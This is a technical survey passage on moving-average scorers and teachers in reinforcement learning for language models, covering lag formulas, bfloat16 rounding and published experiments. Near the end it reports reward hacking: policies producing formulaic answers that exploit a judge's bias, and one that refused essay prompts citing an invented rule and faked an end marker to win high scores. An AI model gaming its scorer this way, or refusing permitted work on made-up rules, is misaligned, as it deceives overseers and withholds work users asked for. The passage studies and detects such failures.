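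The result assumes that the average drift is constant over the period and that the noise has zero mean, constant variance, and no dependence between one interval and the next. Independence is doubtful at H = 1, because Adam averages gradients over several steps, so its successive updates share much of their noise. If the correlation between updates k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ, as it would be for plain momentum of 0.9, the variance falls by a factor of about 11 instead of 199.

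The more important limitation is that a consistent error, such as a growing preference for bullet points, counts as drift and reaches the slowly updated scorer in full. Like the bound, the noise factor describes only the weights, not the accuracy of the scores.

### The measured sweep

Ji and colleagues tested nine combinations of m and H in their captioning system, in which the scorer follows the policy. They trained each policy for 600 updates at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the three runs at m = 0.99, with the lag calculated assuming steady movement.

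| H | Scorer updates | Starting weights left | Lag at step 600 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.2% | 99 | 72.14% |
| 5 | 120 | 30% | 347 | 71.79% |
| 20 | 30 | 74% | 515 | 70.18% |

All three beat both the frozen scorer (66.61%) and full copying after every update (68.73%), even though the scorer at H = 20 still had about three quarters of its starting weights.

The two other momentum coefficients did worse at every interval, and both had their lowest result at H = 5. At H = 1, 5 and 20, one gave 69.58%, 68.18% and 69.29%, and the other gave 68.28%, 66.67% and 69.48%.

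Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between H = 1 and H = 5 at m = 0.99 is not meaningful, and the drop at H = 20 is weak evidence. The advantage of m = 0.99 is clearer because it appears at all three intervals. It averages 71.4% across them, compared with 69.0% and 68.1% for the other coefficients. But the lag does not seem to explain the whole pattern. A run at m = 0.999 and H = 1 would have a lag of 451 updates, between the second and third rows of the table, so one might expect a win rate of about 71%, but no coefficient other than 0.99 got above 69.58% at H = 1. Differences between training runs could account for this.

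The sweep also cannot separate the effect of update frequency from that of lag, because a longer interval at the same m changes both. Runs with (m, interval) set to (0.99, 1), (0.952, 5) and (0.832, 20) would have had the same lag after each scorer update and could have shown whether frequency matters by itself.

The distance between the scorer and the policy is a more direct check on the formulas. At step 600 with H = 1, it was 0.084 at m = 0.99 and 0.605 at m = 0.999. The policy in the m = 0.99 run had moved 0.867 from its starting weights, so the gap was about 10% of the distance travelled. Dividing the m = 0.999 gap by the same 0.867 gives about 70%, but this figure is very rough because the policy in that run followed a different path.

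If the policy had moved steadily in a straight line, the figures would be 16% and 75%. But the learning rate in these runs followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it almost to zero by the end, so the scorer had time to catch up. If the policy's speed had followed that schedule exactly, they would be about 4% and 67%. The measurements fall between the two predictions, which is good enough for choosing m. The slowdown also means that the lag is shortest at the end of such a run, when a flaw that the policy picked up halfway through is mostly in the scorer too.

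The best setting is not always 0.99. *PE-OPSD* (2026) trained an image generator against a slow teacher for 500 steps, and 0.999 worked better than 0.9, 0.99 or a frozen teacher. Zhang and Ba got their best results from 0.99 applied every 10 steps, a lag of roughly 1,000 steps. A sensible first experiment is to fix H, try lags of about 5%, 15% and 50% of the run, and compare them with a frozen scorer.

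### Running the updates

The order of operations matters more than it may seem, because several common mistakes produce no error message.

1. Load the online model and the scorer from the same checkpoint. Keep the scorer's average in 32-bit precision.
2. Score a whole group with one version of the scorer. In the critique loop this includes the first answer as well as all the revisions. If generation and training run at the same time, attach a version number to each score and rescore any group that contains two versions.
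3. Update the online model. If H updates have passed, apply the moving average before scoring the next group. Read the online weights from the optimiser's 32-bit copy, not from the 16-bit copy that produces the outputs.
4. Push the new scorer weights to the inference server, which is the program that generates the grades. Clear its cache of already processed prompts, since the old weights computed it.
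5. Log the distance from the online model to the scorer and from the online model to the starting weights. The ratio of the two should roughly match the formulas above. Every 50 updates or so is often enough, and the starting weights can stay on disk in between.

A developer can update the average after every online update but push it only after every tenth, which adds 4.5 updates to the mean lag. This is usually better than setting H = 10, because it leaves the meaning of m unchanged.

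### Memory and synchronisation

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the 32-bit average takes 4 bytes per weight, or 32 GB. The inference server needs another 16 GB for a copy in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most language models use for generation. Training the online model already takes about 128 GB, so the scorer brings the total to about 176 GB. A frozen or fully copied scorer needs only the 16 GB, so averaging adds 32 GB. The average receives no gradients and produces no outputs, so it can stay in ordinary system memory between updates.

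There are two ways to save memory. As Zhang and Ba point out, a run that penalises the policy for straying from a reference model already stores a second set of weights. If the scorer follows the policy, one slow copy could serve as both reference and scorer, but m would then control how fast both of them change. Das and colleagues save memory in the optimiser. The gap between a model and its moving average records recent updates, so their method uses it in place of the momentum buffer of Muon, an alternative to Adam. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the memory for weights, slow copy and optimiser state from 103.2 GB to 75.4 GB. They tested it only in self-distillation.

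Each full push sends 16 GB to the server, but most of those weights have not changed since the last push. In reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of bfloat16 weights changed between synchronisations. Sending only the changed weights reduced communication about 100-fold. A moving average should give similar savings, because in steady training it moves no faster than the online model.

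The rest of the weights do change, but by too little to reach the next value bfloat16 can represent. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) kept 32-bit weights in the optimiser and still found more than 99.4% of the bfloat16 copy unchanged after a step. The server therefore adds its own lag. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, estimate this lag at 50 to 150 steps for a policy trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If the same holds for a scorer, a nominal lag of 99 updates becomes roughly 150 to 250.

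One experiment suggests that rounding acts much like a deliberate lag. On a task about list functions, a policy served with ordinary rounding reached 66.8% accuracy. With unbiased rounding, the lag disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.3%, because the policy settled too early on giving bare answers. Adding a moving average with a lag of about 100 steps brought accuracy back to 66.6%, and a lag of about 20 steps raised it to 71%.

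Unbiased rounding here means stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. It took 22 milliseconds per push for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 4 for ordinary rounding. Ordinary rounding is probably fine for a scorer on the server if the developer accounts for the extra lag. Every push starts again from the 32-bit average, so the rounding error stays within half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

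### Why a bfloat16 average can freeze

If the average itself is stored in bfloat16, the rounding errors no longer stay small. The format has 7 fraction bits, so neighbouring values differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. Ordinary rounding discards any change smaller than half that gap, or about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

Each scorer update changes a weight by only

(1 − m) × (online weight − scorer weight)

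Rounding in bfloat16 can stop the scorer from following the online model. For example, suppose a weight starts at 0.01 in both models and the online model raises it by 0.000001 at every update, which is about as fast as Adam normally moves a weight at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Near 0.01, bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change has to exceed about 0.00003 to register. At m = 0.99, each update moves the scorer's weight by 1% of the gap between the two models, so the first increment is 0.00000001. After 600 updates the gap is 0.0006 and the increment is 0.000006, still five times too small. The scorer's weight has not moved at all, just as if m had been set to 1.

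At m = 0.99, a weight changes only when the online model's value differs from it by at least 20% to 40%. At m = 0.999, the difference must be at least two to four times the weight itself. Full copies avoid this problem because they overwrite the old value instead of adding a small change to it.

In 32-bit storage, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart, so even the first increment is large enough to change the stored weight. After 600 updates, the scorer's weight has risen by 0.0005, with the expected lag of 99 updates.

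In a bfloat16 average, small weights can change while large ones stay fixed. The resulting scorer mixes old and newer weights that were never used together during training, so it is not simply an older version of the online model.

Researchers who compress optimiser states to save memory have the same problem. *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers* (2025) describes how the stored value swamps the incoming signal, and how a larger momentum makes this more likely. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, estimate that if a fraction P of updates is lost to rounding, a moving average responds about 1/(1 − P) times more slowly. For Adam's average of squared gradients at a coefficient of 0.999, they estimate that P is 0.946 in bfloat16, so the average responds about 18 times more slowly than intended. The effect on a scorer can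 be worse, because its increments are all small, whereas squared gradients are noisy enough that a large one sometimes survives rounding.

Stochastic rounding would let a bfloat16 average move, but it adds noise to every stored weight. Ordinary rounding can also consistently push values in one direction, and *BReD* (2026) shows that an average bias of b per update builds up to b/(1 − m), or 100 times b at m = 0.99. Storing the average in 32 bits avoids these problems and takes an extra 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments in *How to Scale Your EMA* also stored the average in 32 bits and converted it to bfloat16 only for computation. The limit on m in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1 − 0.00000012, which is much closer to 1 than any useful setting.

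A short test before training will catch the mistake. The test uses a copy of the scorer with every weight 1% larger as the online model, then applies 69 scorer updates at m = 0.99 without any training. If the average works, the scorer's weights will grow by 0.5%, half the difference. If the average is stored in bfloat16, they will not change, because each increment is 0.01% of the weight, which bfloat16 rounds away.

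## What experiments with slow teachers as reward sources found

Rounding can freeze a moving average by accident, and the harm this does depends on whether a frozen scorer works as well as a moving one. The most direct test in language models used mathematics problems without an answer key. Using a moving copy of the policy as the scorer led to scores about two points higher than using a frozen copy. Several other systems from 2025 and 2026 also use a slow copy of the policy, but in two of them the copy's contribution to the reward cancels out and doesn't affect training.

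### Moving the vote to a slow copy

Without an answer key, the program can reward answers that match the majority, as in Ding's analysis. This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer, but a policy that always gives the same wrong answer also earns full reward.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, print an example from a policy trained this way. Its working on a fraction problem correctly arrives at 142, and then it gives 0 as the final answer. Their remedy, Co-rewarding-II, takes the label from a slow copy of the policy, the teacher:

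1. The policy writes eight answers to a problem.
2. The teacher writes eight answers of its own, and the most common one becomes the label.
3. GRPO updates the policy, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label.
4. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the policy's.

Unlike a judge, the teacher never receives the policy's answers as input, so the policy can influence the label only through its own weights, which are later used to update the teacher.

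The momentum coefficient rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so the teacher follows the policy quickly at first and hardly moves at the end. After 200 updates, a typical length for these runs, the starting weights still make up a little over a third of the teacher's weighted average. If the policy moved steadily, the teacher would finish about 150 updates behind it. The teacher is therefore closer to frozen than a coefficient of 0.99 suggests.

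Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems. They also trained policies on three rewards computed from the policy's current weights: its own majority vote, its confidence, and the negative entropy of its predictions. All three policies improved quickly and then collapsed, on both an easier training set (MATH) and a harder one (DAPO-14k). The accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell almost to zero. Training with the moving teacher did not collapse on either set, and the teacher's labels became more accurate as training went on. The accuracy of a frozen teacher's labels barely changed.

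The table averages their scores on four mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024. "No slow copy" means the policy's own majority vote supplied the label.

| Policy and training set | No slow copy | Frozen teacher | Moving teacher | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
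| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The moving teacher beat the frozen one in every row, by 2.0 points on average. It did better on 15 of the 16 underlying scores and tied on the other. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Qwen3-8B trained on DAPO-14k reached 94.0% with the moving teacher and 88.4% with the frozen one. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the sampling error on that difference is only about one point.

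The frozen teacher was only 0.7 points better than no slow copy, even though one of these methods collapses. The collapsing method's scores almost certainly come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, because a collapsed policy could not have scored about 90% on GSM8K, as Qwen3-8B did in that method's column. The table therefore doesn't show the main practical advantage of a slow copy, which is that nobody has to find the right moment to stop training.

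The policy could not exploit the frozen teacher as it might exploit a frozen judge, so the two-point difference does not measure the effect of exploitation. It is a reasonable estimate of how much staleness reduces performance over a few hundred updates.

Majority votes from a slowly updated teacher were a worse reward source than an answer key on harder problems. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B scored 16.4% on AIME 2024 with the teacher's votes and 24.6% with the answer key. On GSM8K, the teacher's votes gave the higher score, 94.0% against 87.2%. The majority vote is usually right on easy problems, so an answer key has little to correct, but the most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong, and averaging old weights does not change that.

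The benefits did not always extend beyond mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with the moving teacher produced higher scores than majority voting on most mathematics tests. But the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 44.8% before training to 37.5%, compared with 43.4% after training with majority voting.

Rewording the problems can also stabilise the vote. In Co-rewarding-I, another model rewrites each problem in different words. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. Training stayed stable on MATH without a slow copy but collapsed on DAPO-14k.

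### A slow copy with a quarter of the votes

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the policy in the vote and adds a slow copy, giving 0.99 as an example of a suitable coefficient. The policy supplies 24 of the 32 answers to each problem, and the copy supplies 8. If the answers are split between two values, the copy can overturn a policy majority of 15 to 9 but not one of 17 to 7. Once the policy always gives the same wrong answer, that answer wins every vote, so the copy can help only while the policy's answers still vary. In Co-rewarding-II, by contrast, the policy has no vote.

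M-GRPO also filters out overconfident answers before the vote. It computes the entropy of each answer, which is low when the model was nearly certain of every token, and discards any answer whose entropy is more than 0.75 interquartile ranges below the group's first quartile. If the middle half of the answers had entropies from 0.4 to 0.6, the cutoff would be 0.25.

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MATH without its labels. Their baseline was majority voting by the policy alone.

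| Benchmark | Policy alone, best checkpoint | Policy alone, final | With slow copy, final | With slow copy and filter, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.2% | 47.5% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.7% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.3% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| GPQA | 35.0% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 35.5% |

(The paper labels the "with slow copy" row as a second baseline row. This is probably a mistake, because the text credits M-GRPO with a 7.43-point gain on a coding benchmark, and only that row's score matches it.)

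The slow copy accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the collapsed baseline. It raised the final MATH500 score by 32 points, and adding the filter raised it by less than 0.1 more. The filter also added 2.1 points on AIME 2024, which is five more correct answers out of 240, but lowered the GPQA score by 2.2 points. These results aren't good evidence that the filter helps, though it may. They also don't include a run with the filter alone, so the filter might have prevented the collapse by itself.

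With 32 answers per problem, the number M-GRPO used, the baseline peaked at 74.1% on MATH500, more than five points below the slow copy's final score. The slow copy's gains over the baseline's best checkpoint look small, but that checkpoint's scores match those of a run with 64 answers per problem.

Bai and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per vote delayed the baseline's collapse but did not prevent it. This makes sense if a shared bias rather than noise causes the collapse. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the policy's most common answer, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct once the policy has drifted.

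The runs in *Co-rewarding*, which ended after at most about 330 updates, were too short to show whether a slow copy prevents the collapse or only delays it. In the two-bias model with g = 1.2, a coefficient of 0.99 makes the doubling time about eleven times as long. If majority voting collapsed after 150 updates, a delay of that size would put the collapse after update 1,600. Ding's analysis of majority voting suggests that prevention is possible, because the growth can stop once the policy becomes confident on each problem. A run several times as long would help settle the question, preferably with a constant coefficient so that the teacher does not end up nearly frozen.

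### When the slow copy cancels out

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a slow copy to decide whether thinking helps a model predict ordinary text. Before predicting a token, the model writes a short chain of reasoning, c. The reward is

r(c) = log p(next token | text, c) − log p_slow(next token | text)

Here p is the current model's probability and p_slow is the probability from a slow copy, which is given the same text without the reasoning. The coefficient is 0.999. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 under the current model with the reasoning and 0.2 under the slow copy, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

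Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that neither simple alternative would work. With a frozen copy, the comparison would become too easy as the model improved. With the current weights, the reward would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. To examine this argument, it helps to write the reward as the sum of two quantities:

benefit of reasoning = log p(next token | text, c) − log p(next token | text)

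head start = log p(next token | text) − log p_slow(next token | text)

The head start is the current model's advantage over the slow copy when neither uses reasoning. If the copy is frozen, this advantage can keep growing, so eventually even useless reasoning earns a positive reward. The argument against a frozen copy is therefore sound with respect to the size of the reward.

The argument against the current weights is weaker. With them, the head start is zero, so only the benefit of reasoning remains, and that goes to zero only if the reasoning doesn't help. But there is a real danger that training could increase the measured benefit by making the prediction without reasoning worse, because the same network makes both predictions.

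However, neither argument affects training in the algorithm as published. RLP samples several chains of reasoning for the same text and the same next token, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each chain's reward. The slow copy's log-probability is identical for the whole group, so it cancels, just as the first answer's score does in the critique loop. Suppose three chains give the correct token log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. If the slow copy's value is −1.2, the rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3. If it is −3, they are 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. RLP multiplies the differences from the mean by N/(N − 1), so the advantages are 0.75, 0 and −0.75 in both cases. RLP does not divide by the standard deviation, and its main experiments use no penalty towards a reference model, so the slow copy does not affect the update in any other way.

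The paper tested four values of the coefficient. The average benchmark score rose from 34.0 to 38.8 at 0.99, 39.2 at 0.995, 39.5 at 0.999 and 39.2 at 0.9995. Hatamizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a peak at 0.999. If the code follows the published algorithm, the coefficient could not have caused the differences between these four scores, and their 0.7-point spread shows how much otherwise identical runs vary. This spread helps in judging papers that report a single run per setting. The two-point advantage of a moving teacher in *Co-rewarding* is much larger, although those experiments use different benchmarks and may be noisier.

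In the main experiment, RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens reached only 30.9. RLP's gain comes from rewarding useful reasoning, not from the slow copy.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, adapt the idea to looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before predicting a token. The model can stop early, and the reward for stopping after pass k is

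R(k) = log p_k(next token) − log p_slow(next token) − λ(k − k_slow)

where p_k is the model's probability after k passes, k_slow is the pass at which the slow copy would stop, and λ is the price of an extra pass. The coefficient is 0.995. For a given token, p_slow and k_slow are the same whatever the value of k, so they cancel too. What remains is log p_k − λk.

Here the slow copy still affects training in other ways. The program trains only on tokens for which the copy's predictions are uncertain, and it sets a lower λ where they are more uncertain, so that the model can use more passes on harder tokens. A penalty also keeps the model close to the copy.

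Tang and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model with components removed. With early stopping, the full method predicted 34.8% of the hardest tokens correctly. Accuracy was 34.5% without token selection. It stayed at 34.8% without the penalty on extra passes, though the average number of passes rose from 3.07 to 3.30. Removing both that penalty and the reinforcement-learning loss gave 34.2%. These differences are small, and they reflect how the copy is used rather than how slowly it is updated, since a frozen model could also pick out uncertain tokens.

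At 2.6 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy on the hardest tokens from 34.4% to 37.2%, compared with 35.2% for ordinary next-token training on the same data. As with RLP, this result supports the method as a whole, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the slow copy.

### A slow reference and what it allows

Zhang and Ba use the slow copy only as a moving reference for the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for straying from that reference. On seven question-answering datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model with a search engine averaged 31.2% with GRPO and 34.8% with the moving reference added. A better estimator of the penalty then raised the average to about 42%. On HotpotQA, the moving reference alone raised accuracy to 34.5%, and this gain was less than a third of the total improvement.

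Their equations also show exactly what a moving reference gives up. Let the reward push the policy's weights by v at every update, and let the penalty pull them back by a fraction p of their distance from the reference. With η as the share of old weights that the reference keeps, the gap changes according to

new gap = (η − p) × gap + v

and settles at v/(1 − η + p). The policy then moves at a constant speed of

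v × (1 − η) / (1 − η + p)

At η = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the penalty halves the policy's speed. At p = 0.09, the policy moves at a tenth of its unpenalised speed but never stops. With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy stops when it is v/p from its starting point.

The stability condition from the same equations, p < 1 + η in this notation, helps little in choosing η, because raising η from 0.9 to 0.999 moves the limit on p only from 1.9 to 1.999. The condition rules out a penalty that is too strong but does not rule out a reference that moves too fast.

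The speed formula matters more in a loop with an imperfect scorer. If the reward steadily pushes the policy towards answers that the scorer overrates, a fixed reference eventually stops the drift, while a moving reference only slows it. In the two-bias model, a moving reference behaves like g = 1, neither correcting nor amplifying a bias.

This difference also makes the main result from *Co-rewarding* harder to interpret, because the teacher that supplies the labels is also the reference in the penalty, so freezing it changes both. Part of the moving teacher's two-point advantage may come from a looser penalty rather than from better labels. Better labels probably explain much of the advantage, since the penalty's weight was only 0.001 and the moving teacher's labels did become more accurate. A run with a moving teacher and a separate fixed reference would show how much of the advantage comes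 from better labels.

### How far the results apply to a judge

| Source | What the slow copy supplies | Coefficient | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Labels by majority vote, and the reference | 0.99 rising to 0.9999 | Moving or frozen teacher | Moving teacher ahead by 2.0 points on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | Frozen | Frozen teacher or none | Frozen teacher ahead by 0.7, but the policy's own vote later collapses |
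| Bai and colleagues | A quarter of the votes | 0.99 given as an example | Slow copy or none, final checkpoint | 79.7% or 47.5% on MATH500 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Baseline in the reward | 0.999 | Four coefficients | 38.8 to 39.5, probably noise |
| Tang and colleagues | Baseline, token selection, price of a pass, reference | 0.995 | With or without some of these uses | 34.8%, or 34.2% to 34.8% on the hardest tokens |
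| Zhang and Ba | Reference only | 0.99 every 10 steps | Moving or fixed reference | 34.8% or 31.2% on search questions |

The strongest evidence is against using a policy's current weights to score its own outputs. Two groups saw training with majority voting collapse and found that a slow copy prevented this for the length of their runs. The evidence for a moving copy over a frozen one is reasonable but comes mainly from a single paper, which tested two models on two training sets. The experiments provide almost no basis for choosing between decay rates of 0.99 and 0.999.

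These experiments don't directly test a judge of open-ended writing. Majority voting needs final answers that a program can compare, and essays don't have them. An essay judge has to read the policy's output, and that output can mislead it, so both frozen and moving scorers could do worse than in the voting experiments. Ji and colleagues' captioning system is closer to judging essays, and its moving scorer also beat a frozen one when all the roles started from the same weights.

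The slow copies in the table all follow the policy. This suits mathematics, because a policy that gets better at solving problems also produces better votes, so the copy gets better at scoring without separate training. A scorer that follows a feedback provider may not improve in this way. If learning to write critiques makes grading worse, a frozen scorer could grade better than one that follows the provider.

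The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The policies in the voting experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most comparisons rest on one reported score per condition. Repeating the *Co-rewarding* comparison with a trained judge would need at least three scorers (one with current weights, one frozen and one slowly updated), several seeds for each, and a set of human-labelled answers that is never used in training. The scorers would have to be compared on how well they agree with those labels on the policy's latest answers, because rewards could rise under all three.

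## How a lagging scorer fails and how to detect it

The reward curve alone is a poor guide to whether a slow scorer is working, because the average reward can rise whether the scorer is improving, going out of date or applying weaker standards. The scorer may miss the faults that remain in newer answers, overrate answers that the policy has learned to produce, or gradually take on the online model's mistakes. Remedies for these failures can conflict, since making the scorer follow the online model faster may help it catch missed faults but also brings in that model's mistakes sooner.

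### Stale feedback and stale scores

The best evidence on staleness concerns feedback rather than scores. Li and colleagues' method, ECHO, trains an agent and its feedback provider together on online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions with a search engine (DeepSearch).

To find out whether the agent's mistakes change during training, they collected failed attempts from early, middle and late checkpoints on the same test tasks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, then mapped the descriptions by similarity. In shopping and search, the most common causes moved to clearly different parts of the map as training progressed. In the other two environments, the three phases overlapped more, but the most common causes still shifted.

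They then repeated the training with a frozen feedback provider.

| Model and method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critiques | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen provider | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, learning provider | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critiques | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen provider | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
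| Qwen2.5-7B, learning provider | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

Freezing the provider lowered scores by an average of 8.3 points with the smaller model and 6.0 with the larger one. (The paper reports 9.25 for the smaller model, which does not match its four scores.) On SciWorld, both models did much worse with a frozen provider than with no critiques. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent follows advice that no longer fits its mistakes.

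Some of the loss probably came from the frozen provider's lack of training on these tasks, since it seems to have been the untrained starting model as well as being out of date. The WebShop curves are better evidence of staleness, because the frozen provider looked strong early on and progress slowed only later. Training a provider for half the run and then freezing it would separate the two effects.

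ECHO's scores come from a fixed reward outside the loop, so the experiment supports continuing to train the feedback provider but does not test whether the scorer should also keep learning. This is compatible with using a slow scorer, since the feedback provider in the critique loop still learns at full speed. A conflict could arise if one model both gave feedback and assigned scores, a design that Li and colleagues propose as future work.

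The usual sign of a stale scorer is a growing share of groups where every answer gets the same raw reward, although people can still see differences between the answers. If people see no difference either, the prompts have become too easy, and a newer scorer won't help. Lowering m makes sense only if the online model grades the newer answers better than the scorer does.

### Answers the scorer overrates

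Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school-level mathematics problems without an answer key. The reward for each solution was the log-probability that a judge assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" When the judge used the policy's current weights, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the answer key.

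When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others declared that it was the only logical conclusion. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever one is asked to confirm.

Lag would probably not have prevented the collapse. In the shorter runs, a judge frozen at the starting weights gave about the same accuracy as one with the current weights, and a slowly updated copy lies between the two. With frozen judges from two other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined. Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the rewards from four judges, three of them frozen models from other families. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed.

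A second judge can also fail as a monitor. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies against those judges.

When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the policies eventually earned close to 9 from them, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A developer who monitored training with gpt-oss-120b would have noticed the problem.

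The judges that reasoned before scoring had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and policies trained against them also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues found out why by reading the outputs of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. When asked for an essay about personal habits, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, added a marker that appeared to end its response, and then praised the refusal. They found the same strategy throughout more than 100 outputs.

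The trick also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's outputs over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

Their results also show that a judge's accuracy before training is a weak guide to whether policies trained against it will improve. A 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics scored 89.7 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet training against the first lowered the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b, while training against the second raised them.

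Neither outcome required a change in the judge's weights, so updating a scorer slowly does not address the cause. For open-ended writing, people need to read a sample of recent outputs, especially after the score jumps suddenly. Anyone who had read ten of the Llama policy's essays would have noticed that they were refusals.

### A few known answers as an anchor

Rentschler and Roberts stopped the late collapse by giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. The policy never saw these answers, so it could not behave well on those problems alone. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended run when the judge had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

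Surprisingly, 1% was enough, and the form of the reward may partly explain why. Suppose an honest solution to an ordinary problem gets a 90% probability of "Yes", while a persuasive wrong one gets 99%. Their log-probabilities differ by only about 0.1. On a problem with a known answer, a correct solution might get 99% and a persuasive wrong one 0.01%, a difference of 9.2. One such problem then counts almost as much as a hundred ordinary ones.

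This works because Rentschler and Roberts only subtract the group's mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes most of the difference in size. For a developer who uses standard GRPO, or scores between 0 and 1, 1% may therefore not be enough.

Another of their experiments shows that an anchor does not protect everything. They trained a model on reading-comprehension questions, with half the reward from exact answers and half from a judge that checked whether the passage supported the answer. Compared with rewarding exact answers alone, this raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test of whether a model keeps to the text it is given. But average accuracy on held-out questions from the training datasets fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and accuracy on one of those datasets, DROP, fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

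Essays have no answer key, so the closest substitute is to have people compare two essays. These comparisons are noisier and more expensive than an answer key, and they help only if they cover the kind of essay the policy now produces.

### Errors inherited from the online model

A slow scorer picks up the online model's errors only slightly at each update, so the reward curve stays smooth. The difference between the two models' scores may also look reassuring, because it levels off when both deteriorate at the same speed.

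No published experiment appears to have followed a slow scorer for long enough to show the whole process. The nearest evidence comes from judges that scored with their current weights. In Sarr's small simulation, the judge's scores for the policy's outputs kept rising as its agreement with true quality fell. A slow average of that judge would also have come to agree less with true quality, but after a delay.

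The scorer's lag can give developers early warning of a drop in its accuracy. At m = 0.99, the scorer trails the online model by about 99 updates. If the online model's accuracy on a labelled set of answers has fallen and the scorer's has not, the developer still has time to stop the scorer's updates.

Stopping the scorer's updates protects the scorer but does not repair the online model's grading. The online model needs training on labelled grading examples before the updates resume. Raising m to slow the updates would only postpone the problem, just as lag delays self-reinforcing drift but cannot stop it.

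### Reward models that learn from the policy's answers

A reward model can continue its own training on the policy's latest answers instead of copying weights from another model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called R2M. The reward model receives the policy's internal representation of each answer as well as the text. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the final scoring layer and the small module that reads these representations.

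For each prompt, R2M treats the answer with the highest current score as the better one and the answer with the lowest as the worse one. An extra loss term is meant to widen the differences between rewards within a group. But the formula as printed first rescales the rewards to a standard spread, so the term cannot widen all the differences by a common factor. It mostly encourages one answer to stand out from the rest.

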